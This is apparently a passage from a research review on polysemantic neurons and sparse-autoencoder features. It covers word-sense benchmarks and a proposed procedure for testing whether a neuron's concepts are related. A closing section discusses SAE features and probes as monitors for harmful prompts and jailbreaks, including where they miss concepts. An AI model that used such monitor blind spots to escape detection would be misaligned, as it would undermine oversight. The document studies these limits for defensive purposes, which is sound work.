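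The benchmark finds the SAE feature with the highest activation for the word in each sentence. Ideally, this should be the same feature when the meaning is the same and a different one when the meaning changes. Minegishi and colleagues tested three SAEs that other researchers had published:

| Model | Same meaning, same feature | Different meaning, different feature | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
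| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

Always giving the same answer would be right half the time, so two of the three SAEs were hardly better than chance. In the GPT-2 SAE, the strongest feature was the same for 62 per cent of the pairs with different meanings. We would expect this if the strongest feature often represented the word itself and weaker features represented its sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

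They also compared three functions that SAEs use to decide which features are active. ReLU keeps all positive values, JumpReLU keeps only values above a threshold, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values. Researchers developed JumpReLU and TopK to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features. ReLU had the highest F1 score on PS-Eval, 0.76 in GPT-2's layer 4. The best scores for JumpReLU and TopK were 0.67 and 0.66.

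An F1 score of 0.67 is poor on this benchmark. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest feature, and precision, the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that have the same meaning. Half the pairs have the same meaning, so an SAE whose strongest feature was always the same would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. By this measure, JumpReLU and TopK were no better than an SAE that ignored meaning.

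The ranking may not apply to the SAEs that researchers normally use. Minegishi and colleagues mostly trained their own on sentences from the dataset behind the benchmark, and the ReLU version averaged 531 active features in a layer with only 768 dimensions. Levinson's GPT-2 SAEs averaged 64.

Pairs with different meanings were more likely to have different strongest features in the deeper layers of GPT-2, from about layer 6 of 12, and in SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Both results make sense, because information from the surrounding words has to reach an ambiguous word before the model can distinguish its meanings.

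But an SAE can also score highly on this measure by being inconsistent. Minegishi and colleagues calculate that an SAE whose strongest feature was random would score nearly 100 per cent, because two random features would almost always differ. Attention had a lower F1 score than the other parts of the layer, so its strongest feature probably also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same. The finding about attention is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

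PS-Eval doesn't distinguish homonyms from polysemous words. An SAE gets the same credit for separating the two unrelated meanings of *bat* as for separating two closely related senses of *space*. If a feature responded to what the senses of *space* have in common, PS-Eval would score this as an error.

### A feature that narrows during training

Some features at first respond to a word in all its senses and later specialise in one. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed features through the training of several small language models. To see how the same feature changed, they trained an SAE on each model's earliest saved version, then updated it for each later version they examined.

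Features for individual tokens were present before training, because even a model with random weights gives different tokens different initial vectors, which an SAE can separate. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, developed gradually during training.

One feature in Pythia-410M responded to the token *firm*. In the untrained model, the examples that activated it most strongly included both "hold firm" and "oil firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000 of training, they still included a firm mattress as well as brokerage and design firms. When training ended at step 143,000, all the examples that Xu and colleagues show were about companies.

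They suggest that features for ambiguous tokens sometimes narrow to the most prominent sense as the model learns to use context. If so, a feature that starts as a form detector can later represent a single sense. The two senses of *firm* also share an origin, since the word for a company comes from an Italian word for a signature, which goes back to the Latin for "solid". Most speakers probably don't see the connection, and the shared origin evidently didn't keep this feature responding to both senses.

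Xu and colleagues describe only this example and show just six excerpts from each stage. Those excerpts are the ones that activate the feature most strongly, so it might still respond weakly to firm mattresses. They also don't report which feature, if any, came to respond to the other sense. We can't tell from this how often features narrow, or whether unrelated senses separate earlier in training than related ones.

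### Homonyms and polysemous words compared

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested homonyms and polysemous words separately. Their homonyms include *bank* and *bear*. Their polysemous words, such as *mouse* and *cloud*, have gained a newer sense, often from technology. They wrote sentences using each word in different senses, with first drafts from a language model. The final sets had 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polysemous pairs for each of three models: GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B.

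Scott and colleagues compared the two sentences in each pair at every layer. They measured the cosine distance between the model's activations. They also converted each layer's activations into predictions for the next token, as if that layer were the last one. To compare the predictions, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*D* = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ),

where *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the probabilities of token *i* in the two contexts. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and increases as they diverge. The averages for GPT-2 were:

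| Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, homonyms | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Distance, polysemous words | 0.064 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
| KL divergence, homonyms | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| KL divergence, polysemous words | 1.40 | 8.60 | 16.00 |

The activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging. Llama and Qwen followed the same general pattern, although Qwen's activations moved apart again in the final layer. Two activations can therefore be fairly similar even when the model makes very different predictions from them. Researchers who measure only the distance between late activations could wrongly conclude that a model treats two senses alike.

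An experiment with Llama also suggests that the distance between senses leaves out much of what affects the model's predictions. When Scott and colleagues set the activations of a single layer to zero, the distances between senses in later layers fell by at most about 14 per cent on average, but the differences between predictions fell by 95 to 100 per cent. In GPT-2 and Qwen, however, both measures fell sharply when the zeroed layer was an early one.

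Scott and colleagues then swapped activations between the two sentences in a pair to test whether this would also swap the predictions. After swaps in the late layers, 93 to 97 per cent of the ten most likely tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the activations. This is almost inevitable, because at the end of the network the model computes its next-token prediction from the activations at a single position, so replacing them also replaces the prediction. After swaps in the middle layers, the match was 56 to 79 per cent. This result is more informative, because later layers could still have used the rest of the sentence to undo the swap.

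The results were similar for homonyms and polysemous words, and Scott and colleagues conclude that models resolve both kinds of ambiguity in the same way. The distances in GPT-2 were only slightly larger for homonyms, as we would expect if related senses had more similar activations. People, however, distinguish the two kinds clearly when they rate how related the senses are.

The difference may be small partly because the two lists don't cleanly separate related senses from unrelated ones. The list of homonyms includes *foot*, *head* and *court*, which have related senses, and words like *record* and *permit*, whose noun and verb are closely connected. The list of polysemous words includes some distant metaphors, such as the cloud that stores photos. A comparison between these lists could easily miss a real difference between related and unrelated senses.

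Scott and colleagues also selected pairs of sentences that produced different predictions, which makes large differences in the results less surprising. They didn't compare predictions for two uses of the same sense. A model might also predict different words after "the cat chased the mouse" and "she is afraid of the mouse", although *mouse* means the same thing in both. They did compare the activation distances for homonyms with those for words in reordered sentences, such as *cat* in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.55 for homonyms and 0.22 for words in reordered sentences, so a change in word order alone can't explain the distances for homonyms.

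It is also unclear where in the sentence they took some of the measurements. One pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". All three models process text from left to right, so their activations at *pen* must be identical in the two sentences. Yet the pair passed the check for different predictions in every model, so the check must have used a later position. The other measurements supposedly come from the ambiguous word itself, where the distance between these two sentences could only be 0.

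A better comparison could use sentences that put the context before the ambiguous word, together with people's ratings of how related the word's senses are. Trott and Bergen's 112 English words already have such ratings, so researchers could test whether neurons respond more similarly to two senses that people rate as more related.

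## Tests for whether a neuron's concepts are related

Linguists combine several imperfect criteria to judge whether a word's meanings are related, and the same approach could work for a single neuron or SAE feature. The procedure below has eight steps. Researchers have carried out some of them and parts of others, but no published study seems to apply all eight to the same unit.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a neuron in a language model is active for text about vaccination and for text about computer security. The two topics might share the neuron because both involve keeping out an invader, because the neuron responds to the word *virus*, or by accident. The example and all its figures are invented.

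### Collecting the inputs

The first step is to sample inputs from the neuron's whole activation range. Most surveys use only strong activations, but La Rosa and colleagues covered the full range in an image classifier.

The inputs should also come from more than one dataset. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some BERT neurons seemed easy to interpret from the most strongly activating texts in one dataset but appeared to do something completely different in another.

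A researcher could divide the range into ten bands and draw 50 random inputs from each. A large sample matters because one concept may be much rarer than the other. If one response is 50 times as common as the other, as in one of Foote's neurons, a random sample of 20 inputs has a 67 per cent chance of missing the rarer one. With 250 inputs, the chance is below 1 per cent.

The bands shouldn't define the concepts, however. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that a neuron's groups of concepts overlap across levels of activation.

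### Ruling out a shared word

The second step is to check whether the neuron is a form detector. Ait Hou and Hwa have already compared synonyms with repeated words. For a single neuron, a researcher can change the word while keeping the topic, and the reverse:

| Text | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Medical text with *virus* | 4.4 |
| Medical text with *pathogen* instead | 4.1 |
| Software text with *virus* | 4.0 |
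| Software text with *malware* instead | 3.8 |
| A lesson on Latin vocabulary with *virus* | 0.3 |

The neuron responds to both topics when the word *virus* is absent and barely responds to the word when neither topic is present, so it isn't a detector for the word's form.

Translation can provide a further check. French uses *printemps* for the season and *ressort* for the coil, so a neuron that responds to both French words can't be relying on the English word *spring*. Translation is less useful for the invented neuron, because French and German also use *virus* in both senses.

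*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) comes close to this test. It measures how well each of 131,072 SAE features separates slang from literal uses of words in English, Hebrew and Russian. When one of the more selective features was active, the word was slang 85 per cent of the time, although slang made up only 41 per cent of the tokens. This score pools the three languages, so it doesn't show that the feature works in each of them. The Hebrew and Russian words averaged nearly two tokens per use, so a researcher who measures only one token could miss the feature's response.

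### Measuring the distance between clusters

The third step is to cluster the inputs using a representation that doesn't depend on the neuron. Kopf and colleagues used a separate sentence encoder, and Gupta and Kumar used CLIP. Foote's method is less suitable here because it multiplies each input by the neuron's weights. These products must add up to a large number for every strongly activating input, so the inputs already look somewhat similar before they are clustered.

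The representation should also cover only the part of the input that the neuron responds to. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. When they compared images by the activations of the whole layer, boats and aeroplanes elsewhere in the pictures affected the distances between them. Before encoding images with CLIP, they cropped each one to the region that contributed to the neuron's activation. For text, a researcher could remove words one at a time and keep those whose removal lowers the activation.

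Suppose the clusters for vaccination and computer security have an average cosine similarity of 0.42. The fourth step is to compare this score with the scores for random pairs of concepts. Each pair should combine clusters from two different neurons. The concepts should also be about as frequent as the two being tested, because common topics appear in more varied passages, which could affect how similar their clusters look.

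If the random pairs have a mean similarity of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the result is

(0.42 − 0.15) / 0.10 = 2.7

standard deviations above the mean. With a normal distribution, about 1 random pair in 290 would score this high. Cosines may not follow a normal distribution, so it is safer to count how many random pairs actually reach 0.42. A researcher who tests many neurons also needs a stricter standard, because 1,000 unrelated pairs would produce three or four results like this by chance.

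The frequency-matched comparison is a proposal. Kopf and colleagues compared their scores with those of random descriptions but did not match concepts for frequency. Xu and colleagues subtracted the average similarity of random inputs from that of the inputs that most strongly activated a feature, but they did this to measure how coherent one feature was, not how close two concepts were.

### Trying new items

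English speakers accept "he ate some seagull" because it follows the pattern of *chicken* and *lamb*, which name both an animal and its meat. The fifth step is to make a similar prediction about the invented neuron. If it responds to keeping out an invader, it should also be active for text about mosquito nets, castle moats and customs inspections. Control texts should cover similar topics without involving an invader, such as medical text about broken bones or computing text about spreadsheets.

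The researcher should write down the property and choose the texts before looking at any activations, to avoid inventing a property that fits the results. Suppose the neuron is active for 14 of 20 new texts and 2 of 20 controls. If the property made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about once in 8,000 trials.

This step is also a proposal. Kopf and colleagues had a language model write new texts for each of a neuron's descriptions, but they didn't test a property that might connect two of the descriptions. One neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 would be a good candidate for such a test. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that it responds to triangular shapes, which are found in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. Pictures of other triangular objects, such as sails, road signs and slices of pizza, could test this.

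A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because concepts can be related without sharing a property that extends to other things. Similarly, the word *cap* is polysemous but doesn't follow a wider pattern. A neuron might respond to both Beethoven and deafness because Beethoven went deaf, which gives no reason to expect it to respond to other composers or other illnesses.

### Checking other models

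Linguists look for the same pair of senses in different languages. The sixth step is to look for the same pair of concepts in independently trained models. In each model, the researcher lists the neurons that are strongly active for vaccination and those strongly active for computer security, then checks whether any neuron is on both lists. The researcher repeats this for many random pairs of concepts with similar frequency to estimate how often a pair shares a neuron by chance.

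Suppose the chance rate is 1 per cent per model, and the pair shares a neuron in 4 of 10 models. The probability of at least four matches by chance is

Σₖ₌₄¹⁰ C(10, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000002,

or about 2 in a million. This depends heavily on the chance rate. At 5 per cent, the probability would be about 1 in 1,000. The ten models also shouldn't include the one in which the researcher first noticed the pair, because that model is certain to match.

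*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs of each size differ in their initial weights and in how the training text is shuffled. A researcher could find a pair in one run and test it in the other nine. Two runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in their training error, so it would be sensible to repeat the analysis without them.

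So far, researchers have mostly matched whole neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens across five training runs and found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as neurons in other runs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and that more than 80 per cent keep their counterparts at later stages. But two neurons could both respond to vaccination and computer security and still fail to match because their other triggers differ.

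Two concepts that share a neuron in several models aren't necessarily related. The PolyPythias all learned from the same text, and training may tend to put two concepts on one neuron because they never occur together. Sharing across models trained on different text would be stronger evidence, just as two meanings are more likely to be related if they share a word in unrelated languages.

A pair of concepts that doesn't recur across seeds may still be related. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seeds. The predictions agreed less reliably on rare words and content words than on frequent words and function words. Smaller models diverged early in training and never came back into agreement. Related concepts that are rare could therefore fail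 to share a neuron consistently in small models.

### Following the neuron through training

The seventh step is the counterpart of etymology. Researchers know the early history of few words, but the makers of some language models saved many versions of each model during training. Each Pythia model has 154 saved versions, including one from before training and one for every 1,000 steps after that.

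The researcher measures the neuron's activation in every saved version, both for each concept and for concepts that might connect them. At step 5,000, the invented neuron might be active for vaccination but not for computer security. By step 30,000 it might also respond to quarantine and pest control, and by step 80,000 to computer security. This would suggest that the first response gradually broadened into the second. In an accidental case, the second response might appear without the intermediate ones, perhaps growing from a slight response in the initial weights, as in Lecomte's account.

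The order in which the responses appear is not enough to show that one depends on the other, since a model may learn about vaccination first because it is more common in the text. A better test would be to retrain the model from the same initial weights without any text about vaccination. If the same neuron still comes to respond to computer security, that response didn't depend on the response to vaccination. Removing any text could change the outcome, so the researcher would also need a control run that leaves out a similar amount of unrelated text.

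Nobody seems to have traced two concepts on one neuron through training, but several studies have traced other parts of a model. Xu and colleagues followed SAE features such as the one for *firm*. In a sample of 256 features, some kept responding to the same token, some changed their meaning, and others developed a clear meaning from noisy activity. The features' directions kept changing even after their meanings had settled, so a direction from the final model may not have represented the same thing earlier in training.

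*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains a network similar to an SAE on two or three saved versions of a model at once, which lets it compare features from different stages directly. It finds that some features change from detecting particular tokens to detecting groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. *Start Making Sense(s)* follows ambiguous words through all 154 saved versions of each of nine small Pythia models, but studies attention instead of neurons.

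This step has the same weakness as etymology. Two responses with a common origin can later become unrelated, just as the senses of *check* now seem unrelated to most speakers. Two related responses can also develop at the same time, with neither developing from the other.

### Comparing causes and effects

The eighth step looks at what activates the neuron from earlier layers and what the neuron changes in later ones. PURE does the first part. For each of the 100 images that most activate neuron *k*, Dreyer and colleagues calculate the contribution of every neuron *i* in the layer below:

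*R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × ∂*a*ₖ/∂*a*ᵢ.

Here *a*ᵢ is the lower neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how much neuron *k* would change if *a*ᵢ changed slightly. An algorithm then groups images with similar contributions. Each group represents a "virtual" neuron, and a new image belongs to the group whose average contributions are closest to its own.

PURE divided one neuron into virtual neurons for lipstick and wild boars, and another into ones for hairy dogs and mazes. As measured by CLIP, PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on the activations of the neuron's own layer. But the algorithm always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so finding two groups doesn't show that a neuron has two unrelated concepts. To test relatedness, researchers would have to measure how much the groups' contributions overlap and compare that overlap with known cases.

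A newer method may offer a measure of how related a neuron's concepts are. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups inputs by their contributions but lets the data determine the number of groups. It then divides the neuron's weights between subunits, one for each group. If an earlier neuron contributes much more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets all of the weight from that neuron. If no group clearly dominates, the subunits divide the weight equally.

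Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 2 and 1 from three earlier neurons. The first contributes mainly to vaccination, the second mainly to computer security and the third equally to both. Dividing the neuron into one subunit for each concept gives weights of (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5), which add up to (2, 2, 1). The two concepts share 1 of the 5 units of weight, or 20 per cent. If random pairs of concepts typically shared 5 per cent, this would be evidence of a common cause. Bağcı and colleagues divide neurons to make them easier to interpret without changing the model's output, not to test whether concepts are related.

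*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out that PURE can identify which concept is active but doesn't build its virtual neurons into the network, which makes them hard to study with standard tools. DUNE's subunits are part of the network, so researchers can change one without changing the other. Bağcı and colleagues did this in an image-captioning model. By suppressing the subunits linked to a concept such as cake, they could remove that concept from a caption while keeping more of the other content than they could by changing the original neurons or SAE features.

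Tests should also examine the neuron's effects. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that, in one small model, only some of the features that mark plural nouns influence the choice of verb. A clear cause in earlier layers therefore doesn't guarantee an effect on the behaviour in question.

One test is to replace the neuron's activation with its average value, first in text about one concept and then in text about the other, and compare how the model's predictions change. If words such as *protect* and *block* become less likely in both, the neuron seems to have the same function in each. If the replacement affects unrelated sets of words, the two concepts probably don't have a common function. The neuron's output differs only in strength between the concepts, so any other difference in its effects must come from how later layers combine that output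 with the rest of the context.

The last part of this step is a proposal to present both concepts together. In people, related senses can help each other and unrelated ones can compete. The researcher could put a passage about computer security before a medical text and measure how well the model predicts the medical text, then repeat this with the neuron fixed at its average value. A passage on a topic equally distant from medicine that doesn't activate the neuron would serve as a control. This is probably the least informative test, because both related and unrelated concepts can interfere, depending on how their directions overlap.

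### Expected results

The table gives the typical results for each kind of unit. Few real units are likely to fit a column perfectly.

| Test | Related sharing | Accidental sharing | Form detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a shared word with a synonym | Response remains | Response remains | Response disappears |
| Distance between clusters | Usually smaller than for random pairs | Similar to random pairs | Depends on the word's senses |
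| New items with the supposed common property | Many activate the unit | Few activate it | Only those that contain the word |
| Independently trained models | Pair recurs more often than chance | Usually near chance | Can recur because the models learn the same word |
| Training history | One response may grow out of the other | Responses develop separately | Response to the word often appears very early |
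| Causes in earlier layers | Partly shared | Mostly separate | Shared inputs that represent the word |
| Effects on predictions | Similar for both concepts | Different for each concept | Similar wherever the word appears |

The invented neuron would be a fairly strong case of related sharing. However, the researcher shouldn't multiply the separate probabilities, because similarity between clusters and recurrence across models both depend partly on the training text and so aren't independent evidence.

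The procedure also needs testing on known cases. A researcher could build a counterpart to Schütze's pseudowords by adding up the activations of two neurons that each respond to a single concept. The resulting unit combines the two concepts only because the researcher chose them, so the procedure should classify the combination as accidental. For a case where the concepts are related, the researcher could take a neuron that responds to dogs in general, use only pictures of spaniels and terriers in the first four steps, and use other breeds as the new items in the fifth.

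### When the tests disagree

Some conflicts arise because the tests measure different things. The distance between clusters measures whether two concepts are related, while the later steps test whether that relation explains why they share a neuron. Related concepts can still share a neuron by chance. For example, a neuron might respond to trumpets and violins, whose clusters are close together, but not to flutes, and the pair might never recur in another model.

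The opposite conflict occurs in the neuron for toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP places the dogs far from the windmills, but according to PURE, similar neurons in the layer below contribute to both responses. Dreyer and colleagues see this as a disadvantage of judging the results with CLIP. The conflict raises the question of whether to separate concepts by how they look or by how the network processes them. The contributions should count for more in explaining the network's computation, but CLIP may be a better guide to what a person would consider related.

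Contributions can also be misleading. For two neurons in the same network, images from a single class, such as lacewings, had such similar contributions that they distorted the grouping. Researchers should therefore check whether one class dominates the sample before preferring PURE's result to CLIP's.

Recurrence can conflict with all the other tests. A pair of concepts might share a neuron in several models even though their clusters are far apart, no new items activate the neuron, and the causes are separate. In that case, training most likely favours the combination for some reason other than the concepts being related. The sharing would be accidental in the sense used here, though not random.

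### Relations people do not see

A model might connect concepts in ways that people don't notice, so a researcher could follow the whole procedure and still mistake a real relation for an accident. A possible example is the neuron in PURE that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds. The birds seem unrelated to the clocks and locks, but Dreyer and colleagues apparently found that the neuron responds to white spots, which appear both on dark circular objects and on birds' wings.

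Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for hidden relations on a much larger scale. They selected pairs of SAE features whose directions overlapped considerably but whose descriptions had little in common, and kept the 459,229 pairs with similar counterparts in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They then asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, to look for less obvious relations, such as cause and effect or two things that belong to the same kind of event. At least one model found a plausible relation in 27.7 per cent of the pairs.

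That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models would label pairs that don't overlap as related. A second test by Gong and colleagues provides a better comparison, because it matched each of 3,800 overlapping pairs with a pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. GPT-5-mini chose the overlapping pair as more related 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result would mean that about 29 per cent of the overlapping pairs are related, if the model always chose a related pair over an unrelated one and otherwise guessed, and if none of the comparison pairs were related.

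Hidden relations therefore seem to exist, but may explain only a minority of these pairs. The study concerns features with overlapping directions, not concepts that share one neuron, so the proportion could differ for neurons. The language models might also have missed relations that a person or a more capable model would find.

Gong and colleagues give an example of how hard this is to judge. Both models found no relation between a feature for Beethoven and one for frustration or suffering. The researchers then suggested that Beethoven's deafness might connect the two. This explanation is plausible, but it resembles a folk etymology, and we can't tell whether it is right without testing a further prediction. One prediction is that the feature for suffering also overlaps with features for other artists known for their misfortunes, but not with features for equally famous artists who had easier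 lives.

Part of the procedure can work even if nobody can name the relation. Two concepts that the network treats alike should have common causes in earlier layers and similar effects on its predictions. The main difficulty is that a neuron in an earlier layer may itself be polysemantic. If it responds to both vaccination and computer security by accident, the two concepts will appear to be related in a later neuron that depends on it. To check for this, the researcher would have to trace the contributions back through several layers. PURE examines only one layer, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest extending it to the full circuit.

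## Can one feature be trusted to monitor one concept?

A developer who uses a feature to monitor a concept wants few false alarms, where the feature is active without the concept, and few misses, where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. Whether concepts share a feature because they are related or by accident mostly affects false alarms. Single SAE features tend to make both kinds of error, and classifiers trained on labelled examples usually do better.

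### False alarms from a second concept

Suppose a developer searches a million passages of text for instructions for making weapons, and 100 passages contain them. A feature is active for 90 of the 100, but also for 900 passages about something else. Only 90 of the 990 passages that activate the feature, or about 9 per cent, contain the instructions.

Most of this feature's alarms are false because the target is so rare. It would still look good in many tests, because it catches 90 per cent of the target passages and is inactive for 99.9 per cent of the others.

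If the 900 passages are opera reviews that the feature responds to by accident, they have little in common with the instructions, so a filter that looks for words like *soprano* might remove 95 per cent of the false alarms without losing any hits. If the passages are about the history of weapons, they mention many of the same materials and designs as the instructions, and a filter strict enough to remove 60 per cent of the false alarms might also remove 30 per cent of the hits.

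| | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90 | 900 | 9% |
| Unrelated second concept, with filter | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Related second concept, with filter | 63 | 360 | 15% |

The figures are invented, but filtering is generally harder when the two concepts have more in common. However, a developer must find an unrelated concept before filtering it out, and few would think to test the feature on opera reviews.

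Alarms from a related concept may also be useful. Suppose that 1 in 50 of the history passages comes from a conversation in which the user later asks for instructions, compared with 1 in 10,000 passages overall. Such a request would then be 200 times as likely after a history passage as after an average one, so a reviewer might want to watch the conversation. An alarm on an opera review would give no such warning. Sharing a feature between related concepts is therefore less of a problem if the alarm only selects conversations for review than if it blocks the reply, because blocking would mostly affect people interested in history.

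Developers of real monitors already treat the two kinds of false alarm separately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team measured false alarms on ordinary prompts unrelated to security, and separately on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. When they set the alarm threshold, they gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

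### Why features miss a concept

A feature is sometimes inactive when its concept is present. The fact that several meanings can share a feature, whether they are related or share it by accident, doesn't explain this. The failure is more like searching a text for the word *doctor* and missing a passage about a surgeon.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied two reasons for such misses. One is feature splitting, in which a concept with one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. For example, a mathematics feature may split into features for algebra and geometry. In one SAE, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase *l* and another for those with a capital *L*. Either feature alone would miss many tokens, but both are easy to find, and a developer can use them together.

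The other reason, feature absorption, is harder to notice. In an SAE for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, one feature appears to respond to tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive for *short*, a word the model can spell. A feature for the word *short* is active instead, and its direction includes a small component of the direction for "starts with S". Switching off the *short* feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed that component, switching off the feature had little effect.

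The SAE's penalty on active features causes this. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction *s* and the word *short* has the direction *t*, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations for *short* are *s* + *t*. An SAE can rebuild them from both features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It can also leave the "starts with S" feature inactive and use a single feature with the direction (*s* + *t*)/√2 at a strength of about 1.41. Both options rebuild the activations exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours a general "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on *short*.

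Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with a more common one, the SAE's feature for the more common one was inactive whenever both were present.

A feature for weapons could similarly be inactive for crossbows if the SAE has a separate crossbow feature. Someone who read the texts that activate the weapon feature most strongly would find mentions of swords and rifles, but no sign that the feature misses crossbows.

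Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. The letter features tended to have few false alarms but many misses when few features were active per token, and the opposite when many were active.

SAE features also miss examples of concepts other than first letters. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Many features that seemed easy to interpret were often inactive on the new texts, even though people confirmed that these texts resembled the originals. In all seven types of SAE they studied, average sensitivity fell as the SAEs became wider.

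### Features from general to specific

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and compare this with the set of inputs that activate a feature. A feature detects the concept if every input in the concept activates it, so there are no misses. It separates the concept from everything else if the two sets are the same, so there are no false alarms either.

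One set can also contain another, which lets Zhang and colleagues arrange features from general to specific. They did this for 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of tokens as concepts. For each letter, they found the most specific feature that was active for 70 per cent of the tokens starting with it. This feature closely matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases, and most were too general. The one for *b*, for example, was also active for "getBean" and "listBox". Many seemed to represent a letter near the start of a token rather than the first letter.

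The features' hierarchy also differed from what people would expect. Features for Reuters and CNN came under a more general feature for news media, but features for days of the week were often not under the feature for time. A developer who used the time feature to flag mentions of time could therefore miss some mentions of Monday.

These results suggest that absorption often occurs between two concepts that overlap, with neither containing the other. In one SAE, the feature for *s* missed 682 tokens that start with the letter. Of these, 306 activated a feature for the fragment *st* that also responded to "estanding". About half of the tokens that activated the absorbing features didn't start with the letter.

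Other misses were spread over many features for words and word stems. Together these features accounted for 50 to 71 per cent of a letter feature's misses, but each accounted for only about 1 per cent, so adding one or two of them to the monitor would recover few of these misses.

### SAE features and trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using examples labelled by whether the concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Its weights define a direction, so the probe also reads a single feature in the broad sense. Researchers train the probe's direction to detect the concept, whereas an SAE learns its directions without concept labels.

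In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in prompts. Their data included jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, and they set aside some kinds of jailbreak for testing. They also made some harmful prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in the text.

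The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Single SAE features were generally much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

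The SAE failed to capture some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations, the probes' AUC on new prompts was 0.04 to 0.05 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had learned the concept of harmful intent badly or the model had no single concept of it. The boundary of harmful intent depends partly on the rules people follow when labeling prompts. Kilgarriff argued that word senses depend on a purpose, and the same could be true of harmful intent. If an SAE is trained without information about the developer's purpose, there is no particular reason for it to learn a feature with the same boundary.

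Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAE features to help most in difficult conditions, such as when there are few examples or many wrong labels. With few examples, they chose the best method for each task on one set of data and measured its performance on another, with and without SAE probes among the options. Including SAE probes did not improve average performance. SAE probes were also no better than ordinary probes on average when labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

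One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 for detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. After the sentences were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it was completely inactive for the French phrase. This makes it closer to a detector of the English phrase than to a feature for the concept, but its description doesn't mention that limit.

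### How clean the most active features are

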